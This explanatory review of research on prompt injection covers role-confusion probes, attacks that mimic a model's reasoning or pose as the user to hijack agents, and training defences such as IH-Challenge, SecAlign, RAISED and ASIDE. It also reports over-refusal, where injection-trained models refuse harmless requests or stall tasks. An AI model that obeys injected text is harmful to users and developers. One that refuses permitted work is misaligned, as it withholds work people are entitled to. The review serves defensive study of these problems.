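A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's hidden state. In ordinary chats, text labeled "user" usually reads like a question or request, so a probe trained on chats could learn to detect that style instead of the label.

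To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put each one under five labels: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning. The words were the same in all five copies, so a probe could learn only what the label itself changes in the hidden state. For a token *t* with hidden state *h<sub>t</sub>* in a middle layer, the probe gives a score that they call Userness:

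$$\mathrm{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

This is the probe's estimate of the probability that the token is under the user label. Each of the other roles has a score defined the same way, and a token's scores add up to 1. A passage's score is the average over its tokens.

The probes were not trained on conversations, but they sorted a real one correctly. In a chat about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the model's reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers.

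### When style and label conflict

The researchers then removed every label from the same chat, and the reasoning still scored 83% for the reasoning role. When they put the whole chat under the user label, the reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role and 2% for Userness. The style of the text affected the hidden state in the same way as the label, and more strongly when the two conflicted.

A further test came closer to indirect injection. It used 200 conversations and put everything, including real users' messages, under the tool label. If the label decided the role, the Userness of those messages should have dropped to about zero:

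| Model | Userness, user label | Userness, tool label | Tool score, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong label lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. But this test put a whole chat inside the tool output, while an attacker usually controls a few lines of a long page. The confusion was less complete in 100 attacks on an agent through web pages, where the injected command averaged 51% for the user role and 33% for the tool role.

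Position matters too, at least for system prompts. When Ye and colleagues put a correctly labelled system prompt 100 tokens into the text, it scored 5% for the system role in gpt-oss-20b. Unlabelled text at the very start scored close to 100%.

### Role scores and successful attacks

If models give text authority because it sounds like a trusted role, imitating that role should work as an attack. Ye and colleagues tested this with text that imitates a model's own reasoning. Against six OpenAI models, two open-weight and four closed, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time on harmful requests that the models otherwise almost always refused. The success rate was above 80% for the open-weight models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% for three versions of GPT-5. Rewriting the planted text in a neutral style while keeping its argument cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%.

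Those requests were in the user's message, which makes them jailbreaks. The method also worked from a web page, hijacking agents in 56% to 70% of attempts. Ordinary injections hijacked gpt-oss-20b in 26% of attempts and the other models in 0% to 2%.

Rewriting a passage changes many things at once, so another experiment kept the injected command fixed. The researchers wrote 212 short framings for the command, some attributing it to the user and others to a tool or another speaker. They hid the framed command in Wikipedia pages that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise, and calculated Userness for the words of the command alone. In 1,000 attempts, the command's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

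Userness predicted an attack's success even in a logistic regression that controlled for the declared speaker. The control was needed because framings that name the user might be better attacks for some other reason. The coefficient for Userness was 6.01, so each rise of 10 percentage points went with about 1.8 times the odds of success (e<sup>0.601</sup> ≈ 1.8). This experiment covered only gpt-oss-20b, the model most easily hijacked by ordinary injections.

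### Does the role score measure a cause?

A framing could raise both Userness and the success rate without one causing the other. For instance, setting the command apart from the rest of the page could make it both more user-like and harder to overlook.

Mogford, a professional red-teamer, reproduced the main effects on gpt-oss-20b and tried to settle the question by changing the model's hidden state without changing the text. Pushing the state along the probe's reasoning direction barely changed the attacks' success rate. However, pushing it along a direction calculated from successful and refused attacks also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak to change anything.

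Mogford then replaced the hidden state of the whole planted passage with the state from its neutral version. The success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. The tests used only 16 harmful requests, and Mogford concluded that they could not show whether role confusion was the cause.

Charles Ye (charlescye online) agreed that the probe's direction is only a measurement and does not control behaviour. Ye bases the causal argument on the experiment with the fixed command. The hidden state comes before the answer, so the answer cannot have caused it. Some other factor could have caused both, but it would have to respond to real labels and to claims about the speaker, and also affect compliance. Ye argues that any such factor would be the perceived role or part of it.

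This works only if the framing affects the answer solely through the perceived role. The framing stays in the prompt, so the model could also respond to it in other ways. The experiment makes it likely that role confusion contributes to successful attacks, but it does not rule out other explanations.

The answer may also differ between models. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) found that the role signal was causally linked to following injections in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B. Yet in a model of the same type as Qwen3-30B, the probes gave user-style text under the tool label a Userness of 76%. A model can apparently represent text as having the wrong role without this determining what it does.

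Russinovich also looked for a direction tied to behaviour by comparing hidden states when a model followed an embedded instruction with those when it resisted. Subtracting this direction from every token of tool output lowered the attack success rate in five open-weight models from 21–100% to 0–17%. Adding it raised the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 13.5% to 55.8%. The hidden state of the injected text therefore affects whether a model follows it, but this direction may not represent the speaker's role.

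The defence worked less well when the injected text only changed a value in a tool call that the user wanted anyway, such as the account number in a payment. With these attacks, Russinovich could predict the outcome from the hidden state only once the model was writing the value.

### Telling an instruction from data

Yu and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden state distinguishes a command to be carried out from one that is only to be processed. In one of their examples, the user asks the model either to do a sum or to summarise a note containing the same sum. They wrote 1,440 such prompts for each of two models, half of them with quotation marks around the command. In the strictest test, they reversed the link between quotation marks and the command's role after training the classifier, so a classifier that relied on the marks would fail.

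The classifier separated instructions from data with an AUROC of 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508, which is close to chance.

The distinction was thus available in both models, but this does not contradict the role-confusion account, because the prompts stated openly which commands were data, everything was in the user's message, and no text imitated another speaker. The classifier may also have detected which task the user wanted done, a calculation or a summary, rather than whether the command was data.

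Yu and colleagues used activation patching to test whether changing this signal changes behaviour. They ran the model on one prompt, the donor, and copied its hidden state at one layer and token. They then inserted that state at the same place while the model processed another prompt, the recipient, and checked whether the output changed. In 100 pairs, the donor asked about the weather and the recipient asked for a calculation, and the model had to name the right tool. They patched the last token before the answer.

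They also patched only part of the state. The role direction *d* is the average state for instructions minus the average for data, scaled to length 1. Replacing only the part of the recipient's state *h* that lies along *d* gives

$$h' = h + d\,d^{\top}(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

Suppose a state had just two numbers, and the first lay along the role direction. If the recipient's state were (1, 5) and the donor's (4, 2), patching the role component would give (4, 5), and patching everything else would give (1, 2). These are the shares of pairs in which Qwen-2.5-7B switched to the donor's tool:

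| Layer | Whole state | Role component only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

The classifier could already identify the role in layers where patching the role had no effect. From layer 18, a single direction out of thousands accounted for most of the switches.

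Both prompts in each pair were genuine requests from the user, so the effect of swapping the direction doesn't show that the model uses role to decide what to do. If the direction had carried only role, its value should have been about the same in both prompts, and swapping it should have changed little. By layer 18, it probably also carried information about which tool to name. Yu and colleagues describe the test as a measure of how sensitive the model is to this direction, not a comparison of instructions with data.

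The results on attacks support this caution. On simple synthetic attacks, adjusting Qwen-2.5-7B's hidden state along the role direction lowered the attack success rate from 46% to 26%. In the simulated office chat of AgentDojo, the benchmark of agent tasks, the same kind of adjustment had almost no effect:

| Direction adjusted | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 32.5% |
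| Random | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Role, from instructions and data | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Outcome, from successful and failed attacks | 21.2% | 19.5% |

The late hidden state does affect whether attacks succeed in these tasks. When the researchers inserted the layer 20 state from successful attacks into runs that had resisted, the attack succeeded in 65.4% of them, compared with 5.6% for a random direction. But a whole state carries far more information than role, and the directions that reduced attacks were specific to their setting. For example, the direction from office chat did little against text planted in an agent's stored memory.

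### Late layers and indirect injection

Wen and colleagues also compared the effect of patching at different layers of Qwen3-4B, which played a customer service assistant that was supposed to answer only questions about its company's products. A classifier could tell attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy from the first of the 36 layers onwards. But inserting the average state from resisted attacks had little effect up to layer 18, while at layer 24 it reversed 92% of the successful attacks. In the five models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, the effect peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through the network.

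Some of this pattern is expected. Just before the answer, the last token's hidden state must contain much of what the model is about to write, so replacing that state will often change the output. A change made to one token at an earlier layer can be lost when later layers draw on the other tokens again. Wen and colleagues therefore describe layer 24 as a point where the outcome can be changed, not as the place where the model determines it.

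They also tested prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted, so differences in wording could not explain why it resisted. Inserting the average state from runs where the model resisted at layer 24 raised the rate of resistance from 57% to 93%. Inserting the average state from runs where it obeyed barely changed the rate, at 54%.

To test indirect injection, the researchers put injected text into simulated search results on 300 topics and averaged the hidden states from cases where the model resisted. Inserting this average reversed at most 43.3% of the successful attacks, and a random vector of the same size did equally well. They think the average mixed too many topics to contain much information about resisting.

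In a smaller set of indirect attacks, inserting the average activations from resisted direct attacks at layer 24 reversed 95.5% of the 44 successful attacks. Inserting the average from the indirect attacks themselves reversed 15.9%. The difference between obeying and resisting seems to take a similar form in both kinds of attack, when the inserted average isolates it clearly.

However, the patched model refused. A model that resists an injection in a web page normally answers the user's question, so the patch may have triggered a general tendency to refuse that has little to do with who is speaking.

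When Mistral-7B acted as an agent, patching a single token did no better than a random change, even though a classifier could detect with perfect accuracy from the first layer whether a tool's output contained an attack. Patching also had a much weaker effect on Qwen3-4B with reasoning turned on. Wen and colleagues suggest that in these settings the outcome develops over many generated tokens.

### Misperceiving the speaker or failing to act

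A model may obey injected text because it wrongly represents the text as coming from the user. It can also obey even when it has registered that the text comes from elsewhere or is suspicious.

Good evidence shows that models sometimes detect an injection but fail to act against it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe detected this in the model's hidden state. In 47.0% of these turns, the model explicitly identified the risk but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it did not discuss the risk. *Who is In Charge?* similarly reports that when the system prompt and the user conflict, the model detects the conflict but has no stable rule for preferring the system prompt.

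A classifier's success is weaker evidence because it shows only that the hidden state contains information about the attack, not that the model uses it. The classifier may also be detecting unusual wording rather than who wrote the text.

Role probes could miss the true label even if it is present in the hidden state, because the direction they find reflects both label and style, and style dominates. One could test this by training a probe on text in which style and label vary independently, much as Yu and colleagues did with quotation marks, and checking whether it can identify the tool label on text that sounds like a user. If no such probe can do this, misperception would become much more plausible.

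If one could, the next step would be to strengthen the tool signal in the injected tokens without changing the text. If the model then returned to the user's question, it had probably followed the injected text because it misperceived who was speaking. If it kept obeying the injected text, the problem would lie in how it uses its knowledge of the speaker. Mogford's experience shows that such a test needs two controls: a change known to alter the outcome, and a random change of the same size.

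Both explanations may be true, even of the same model. Gupta and Tembey adapted a role probe to measure how much injected text resembled a system prompt. The probe was better at distinguishing successful attacks from harmless prompts than at distinguishing failed attacks from them, with AUROCs of 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones on Qwen3.6-35B, and 0.802 and 0.757 on Gemma-4-26B. PIShield, the classifier trained to detect injections, did better on the failed attacks. These results would make sense if role confusion helps attacks succeed and recognising an attack helps the model resist it.

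The type of attack probably matters too. Text written to look like a message from the user can lead a model to mistake it for one. A model might answer a plain question at the bottom of the bridge page even if it correctly identifies the question as part of the page.

### What this explains about differences between models

Role confusion appeared in every model that Ye and colleagues probed, which limits how much it can explain about the differences between them. User-style text under the tool label had a Userness of 88% in gpt-oss-20b and 85% in gpt-oss-120b, but ordinary injections hijacked gpt-oss-20b in 26% of attempts and gpt-oss-120b in at most 2%. Role was about equally readable in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen followed injected text much more often in the six-model scan by Yu and colleagues.

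These comparisons are rough, because the probes and the attacks used different texts. They still suggest that much of the difference between models comes from what a model does with its representation of the speaker, or from whether it recognises a particular attack. Ye and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that current models resist mainly by recognising attacks they have learned, so a rephrased attack can still succeed.

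Wen and colleagues compared the base version of Qwen3-4B with the version trained to follow instructions. A classifier could detect attacks perfectly in the first layer of both, but the base version followed 65% of the attacks and the trained version 28%. Training had changed how the model responded to attacks, even though the base version's hidden state already contained information about them.

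For closed models, the evidence is all behavioural. The attack that imitates reasoning worked on four of them, but it was much less effective on each when the text was in a neutral style, as the role-confusion account predicts. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that most leading closed models had learned to resist the attack by June 2026. It suggests that they do this by treating their own reasoning as untrustworthy, not by perceiving roles correctly. charlescye suspects that heavy training against attacks makes models give less weight to roles in general, but the evidence for this is anecdotal.

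Outsiders could repeat the fixed-command experiment on a closed model, without seeing its hidden state, by changing only the claimed speaker and measuring how often the attack succeeds. If the success rate changed, the model would be responding to a cue that attackers can fake. A rate that stayed near zero would be ambiguous, because the model might be reading the role label correctly or might recognise the command as dangerous.

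## How does training change whose instructions a model follows?

Training can turn a model that often follows injected text into one that rarely does. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model Gemma-4-12B and lowered its attack success rate (ASR) on the agent benchmark AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%. The model's size and basic design stayed the same, so the change must have come from the training. Before-and-after tests like this one are the clearest evidence that training affects susceptibility, but they cannot show that it explains the gap between any two particular models.

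Such a model may have learned to tell whose text it is reading, or it may only recognise the kinds of attack from its training. Tests that move the same text to a different place suggest that models often rely on shortcuts.

### Pretraining and instruction tuning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of text, mostly from the web. Zverev and colleagues point out in their ASIDE paper that this text has no labels saying which tokens are instructions and which are data. On the web, an answer often follows a question, so a pretrained model may well continue the bridge page by answering the planted question, whoever asked it.

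Instruction tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. If the examples contain only instructions the model should follow, training rewards following instructions and never penalises following one in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues found that tuned models were also more susceptible to context in general.

Ordinary instruction tuning can apparently teach a model some separation between instructions and data if the training examples mark where the data begins. When Zverev and colleagues tuned standard models on attack-free examples with markers around the data, the SEP score, which measures this separation, rose from 33.1% to 45.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 51.9% to 68.7% for Llama-2-7B.

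### Teaching a ranking of sources

Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024, ranking the system message first, the user second and tool outputs last. They trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts between these sources, using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*). OpenAI later added a developer role between the system and the user.

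Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset that OpenAI released in March 2026, state the rule formally. Let *C<sub>i</sub>* be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting down from the most trusted role. Starting from all possible responses, the set of acceptable ones shrinks step by step:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

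If the user asks for only the year the bridge opened, the model can't also answer the planted question without disobeying the user, so it should ignore the planted question. But if the user just asks when the bridge opened, the model can answer both questions by giving the year and the designer, and this rule allows that. The rule is looser than the one in OpenAI's early Model Spec, which treats text in a tool output as information by default. The difference could matter because GPT-4 was especially likely to follow BIPIA's requests to add something to an answer.

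Each task in IH-Challenge has a high-priority message, a blank space for a lower-priority message, and a short Python program that grades the response. For example, the high-priority message may require every response to include the word "kiwi". The lower-priority message is written to get a response without it, and the program checks whether the word is there. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a failure would reflect which message the model followed rather than a lack of skill. They graded with programs because a model in training can learn to exploit the mistakes of a language model grader.

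A second model, without safety guardrails, fills in the blank during training. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, gets the grade, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the responses with higher grades more likely. The attacking model stays fixed, but its attacks become harder to resist because they have to work on a model that keeps improving.

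A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing anything that looks suspicious, so one group of tasks contains harmless requests that look forbidden. For example, the system message might give a password and say it is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal the password.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and compared it with the original:

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
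|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Resisting injections, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Resisting injections, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Granting harmless requests, TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
| Science questions, GPQA Diamond | 83% | 83% |
| Chat responses preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
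| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The training tasks mostly involved simple constraints on a response, so the improvement on attacks against agents suggests that what the model learned carried over to other situations. However, the gain was 56 percentage points on one injection benchmark and only 3 on the other. The perfect score also comes from a fixed set of attacks.

People who could revise their attacks still had some success. Guo and colleagues paid 127 red-teamers, with bonuses for attacks that worked. The red-teamers' attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained model, even though they averaged more attempts per task against the trained model (52, compared with 33). Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train another model to attack the trained model. The attacking model's success rate started low and gradually climbed.

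The training had little effect on science and mathematics scores, but people would probably notice the drop in chat quality. Needless refusals would have been a bigger problem without the tasks designed to prevent them. When Guo and colleagues left those tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

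### Preferred and rejected answers

SecAlign, a method from Sizhe Chen and colleagues, trains a model on pairs of answers to prompts that contain an injection. In each pair, the preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* does what the user asked and the rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>* does what the injected text asked. For the bridge page, these could be the year and the designer. The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises the loss

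$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)* is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *π<sub>0</sub>* is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. The function *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Bolliger and Jäger cite SecAlign's finding that the log-probability gap between the two answers was 2.8 times as large with DPO as with supervised fine-tuning alone.

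SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, gives untrusted text its own role in the chat template. It also places the injection before or after the data at random, so the model cannot learn to ignore whatever comes last. The original model writes both answers used in training, the preferred one in response to the clean prompt and the rejected one in response to the injected instruction alone.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms in the bracket, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to give the preferred answer. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and training halves the probability of the preferred answer and divides that of the rejected answer by a thousand. The bracket rises from 0 to 6.2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.43. The loss also does nothing to directly preserve the model's behaviour on clean prompts.

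Bolliger and Jäger adapted DPO to a hierarchy of five levels: platform rules, the developer's prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. They number the levels from 0 to 4 and subtract an offset inside *σ*, so that the preferred answer has to win by a larger margin in more serious conflicts. When level *j* tries to override level *i*, the offset in their main version is

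$$\delta(i,j) = \alpha\,(j-i)(4-i)$$

With *α* set to 0.3, the offset is 4.8 when a tool output tries to override the platform's rules, but only 0.3 when it tries to override the user's message. The latter is the conflict that arises when injected text competes with a user's question, and its offset is the smallest of the ten possible conflicts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted loss improved obedience to the ranking overall and produced half as many needless refusals as standard DPO. Whether it helps with injection in particular would depend on the result for conflicts between tool outputs and user messages.

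### Imitating the model's own clean behaviour

Training against injection can also make a model too wary of tool outputs. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to change a password without further help. A tool sends a verification code to the user's inbox, which the agent can read. The original model fetched the code and changed the password, but a model trained to resist injection stopped and asked the user for the code. Of seven such tasks that the original Gemma-4-12B could complete, the SecAlign++ version left four unfinished. Dhouib and colleagues chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the results do not show how common it is.

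Their method, RAISED, tries to avoid this by using the original model as the teacher. A frozen copy of the model first creates tasks with working tools, including many in which the agent has to act on something in a tool output. The copy solves each task, and Dhouib and colleagues keep only the solutions that pass an automatic check. The same model then writes injections for some of the tool outputs, without seeing the user's request. This produced 10,000 examples for each model.

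In the second stage, a trainable copy, the student, learns to predict what the teacher predicted before anyone added an injection:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big), \qquad h'_i \in \{h_i, \tilde h_i\}$$

For each token *i* that the teacher wrote in a solution *τ*, *q<sub>i</sub>* is the teacher's probability distribution over the next token, given the clean text so far, *h<sub>i</sub>*. The student receives either the same clean text or a version with injections, *h̃<sub>i</sub>*, each about half the time, and its target is *q<sub>i</sub>* in both cases. It therefore learns to keep its existing behavior on clean text and to continue as though the injection were absent on injected text. Ignoring the whole tool output would be a poor strategy, because the injected version still contains the legitimate parts.

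On AgentDojo, the results for two open-weight models were as follows:

| Model and training | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, original | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B, SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B, RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, original | 48.5% | 39.9% | 11.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, SecAlign++ | 50.2% | 47.7% | 4.0% |
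| Nemotron-3-Nano, RAISED | 50.2% | 46.4% | 0.5% |

SecAlign++ and RAISED both nearly eliminated successful attacks on Gemma, but SecAlign++ reduced its utility more. The difference in utility was larger on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tool outputs can include instructions that the agent should follow. When there was no attack, Gemma completed 61.7% of AgentDyn tasks before training, 45.6% after SecAlign++ and 60.0% after RAISED. RAISED also lowered the attack success rate against Qwen3.8-27B, which already resisted most attacks.

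Training longer with SecAlign++ can make a model more secure but worse at programming. Doubling the number of steps lowered Nemotron's attack success rate on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but it also lowered the model's score on a set of short programming problems from 64.6% to 13.4%. These figures come from Dhouib and colleagues' own runs of SecAlign++, a rival to their method, with much less training data than the original recipe uses.

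RAISED and SecAlign++ also differ in training data as well as objective, since SecAlign++ trains on single-turn instructions without tools while RAISED trains on agent tasks. When Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma with DPO on RAISED's data, its utility without an attack was 82.2% on AgentDojo and 55.6% on AgentDyn, and its attack success rates were about as low as RAISED's. Most of RAISED's advantage over SecAlign++ therefore seems to come from the training data, with a smaller contribution from the new objective.

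The training objective made a clearer difference to ordinary behaviour. Dhouib and colleagues trained models on the same examples with different objectives, then measured how far each model's predictions had moved from the original model's on 500 questions that involved no tools or injections. The divergence with DPO was 29 times as large as with self-distillation, and the divergence with supervised fine-tuning was 44 times as large as with self-distillation.

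Training seems to have changed how Gemma responds to an injection more than how it detects one. In the early layers, adding an injection altered the hidden state in much the same way before and after training. The effect peaked around layer 31 of 48, where RAISED cut it by about half. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared Qwen3-4B before and after instruction tuning.

These results all come from attacks written without reference to the defended model. Dhouib and colleagues also tried a program that adapts its attacks to the target, but in most cases it never found a successful attack to learn from. They do not count this as evidence of robustness, since a stronger program might have succeeded.

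### Marking data in the embeddings

The methods so far change a model's parameters and leave it to learn what the role markers mean. ASIDE, the method from Zverev and colleagues that rotates the embeddings of data tokens, puts the distinction into the input itself. It treats the numbers in an embedding as pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a)$$

The rotation turns a pair (3, 1) into (−1, 3), which has the same length but points in a perpendicular direction. It adds no parameters and preserves the angles between data tokens, so their relationships to one another stay the same. The application has to mark which text is data, and an attacker who writes inside that text cannot undo the rotation.

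The model still needs instruction tuning to learn how to use the rotated embeddings. Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE with ordinary tuning and with an earlier method, ISE, which adds a learned vector to the embeddings of each role. These are the SEP scores for four of their six models:

| Model | Pretrained only | Ordinary tuning | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.9% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
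| Llama-2-13B | 48.3% | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.5% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

ISE did no better than ordinary tuning, although it also marks every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier could identify each token's role perfectly from ISE's embeddings, but in later layers the classifier's accuracy dropped to about the level of the ordinary model. With ASIDE, accuracy stayed higher throughout. Labeling tokens at the input may therefore have little effect unless the rest of the network preserves the label.

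The largest improvement, 44.1 percentage points for Mistral-7B, is somewhat uncertain because the share of instructions in the SEP dataset that this model carried out fell from 45.0% to 25.3%, so its score is based on fewer cases. For Llama-3.1-8B the share fell from 70.3% to 63.0%, while for the four models in the table it stayed about the same or rose. Attacks on Mistral-7B also became much less successful, which suggests that at least part of its improvement was real.

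Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the rotation was responsible. In 1,000 cases with a stray instruction in the data, they gave only that instruction the unrotated embeddings normally used for instructions. The ASIDE model then followed it almost twice as often, although the words were identical. The role signal therefore affects whether a model trained this way follows an instruction. Ordinary models have no such signal to switch, so the test cannot show how much perceived role matters in them.

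ASIDE's developers tested it only on single exchanges. It lowered the average success rate of direct attacks by 8.6 and 9.4 percentage points on two benchmarks and by 2.7 on a third, but did not lower it on a fourth.

### Learning shortcuts instead of roles

Most training against injection places attacks only in the less trusted role. A model can then succeed by recognising what an attack looks like, without checking which role it came from. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The Illusion of Role Separation* by moving the same sentence between roles.

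Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the 2024 instruction hierarchy. In the test, the system message limited what the model could do, for instance when giving financial advice, and the user made a request that broke those limits. The researchers added a sentence that lifted the limits, either to the user's message or to the system message. A model that follows the hierarchy should refuse in the first case and comply in the second, because only the system message can lift the limits it sets.

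The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% of the time when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively, so its behavior depended less on which message contained the sentence. A test that put the sentence only in the user's message would have missed this change, because both versions would have seemed almost perfectly robust.

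To see which shortcuts a model learns, Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks, so the model could not memorise them. In each example, the user's message could be read either as an instruction or as data. In one, the system prompt contains an instruction to classify a question as being about a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response is "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question.

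The training raised the share of attacks that the model resisted from 10% to 90% on one test and from 4% to 33% on two others. But when Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the responses hardly changed. The model had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training raised the three scores to 94%, 96% and 72%.

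The improved model had another shortcut: it treated whatever came first as the privileged instruction. When the researchers put two general sentences about being an AI assistant before the real task in the system message, accuracy on a simple password-checking task dropped from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same kind of text after the task did much less harm. The effect also appeared when they inserted empty filler tokens, or left the text alone and changed only the numbers that encode each token's position, so position itself was a cause.

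More varied examples also reduced this problem, but Wang and colleagues expect that fixing one shortcut will leave others. They propose putting a large gap between the position numbers of the system's tokens and the user's, which makes the boundary easier to detect. They report that this reduced the model's reliance on superficial cues.

IH-Challenge also puts its attacks only in lower-priority messages, so this criticism partly applies to it. Its tests for needless refusals offer some reassurance, because they change what the higher-priority message permits and check whether the model then grants the request. GPT-5-Mini scored 79% on the version drawn from IH-Challenge before training and 100% afterwards. The trained model must therefore take the higher-priority message into account, but unlike Wang and colleagues' experiment, the test does not move an identical sentence from one role to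 another.

### The same attack in a different wrapper

Injected text can reach a model as a retrieved document, a tool output or a message from another agent. Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026), in *TRACER*, tested whether resistance learned in one of these settings carries over to the others. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and school-level maths problems. The model first solved a problem, then received the attacker's text, and then answered again. Their ASR is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong:

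$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{answers right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{answers right before the attack}}$$

Six versions of the model were saved during training on attacks that arrived as follow-up messages in the conversation. When tested on attacks of this kind, they had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 18% (173 of 960 cases). The average rose to 53% (509 of 960) when the same attack strings were presented as retrieved documents.

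Part of this gap existed before training, when the model's ASR was 65.5% for documents and 41.4% for follow-up messages. If these figures are comparable with those for the trained versions, training lowered the ASR by about 23 percentage points for follow-up messages and about 12 for documents, so roughly half of the benefit carried over to documents.

The measure also captures more than obedience to injected instructions. Some of the attacks gave a supposedly verified answer or a false line of reasoning, so a wrong second answer may mean the text misled the model. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a document seems more authoritative than a casual message, but note that the wrappers also differ in format and position.

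Their own method, TRACER, includes the wrapper in the training. It rewards the model for keeping a correct answer after an invalid attack and for changing its answer when new evidence is valid. It also keeps parts of the model's reasoning close to what it was before the attack, an idea similar to RAISED's. Results for the 3B model depended on which wrappers it had met in training:

| Wrappers used in training | ASR, documents | ASR, other wrappers |
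|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.5% | 41.4% for follow-up messages |
| Documents | 6.1% | 25.7% for tool outputs, 26.5% for agent messages |
| Documents and tool outputs | 5.2% | 13.9% on average across all four wrappers |

Training only on documents protected well against attacks in documents but less well elsewhere. Training only on tool outputs protected more evenly, with an attack success rate (ASR) between 15.0% and 20.2% for every wrapper. A 7B model trained for a single pass on documents had an average ASR of 9.4% across the four wrappers, so larger models may generalise better from the same training. Attacks designed with the defence in mind still succeeded 23.8% of the time against the 3B model trained on documents, compared with 70.0% against the original model.

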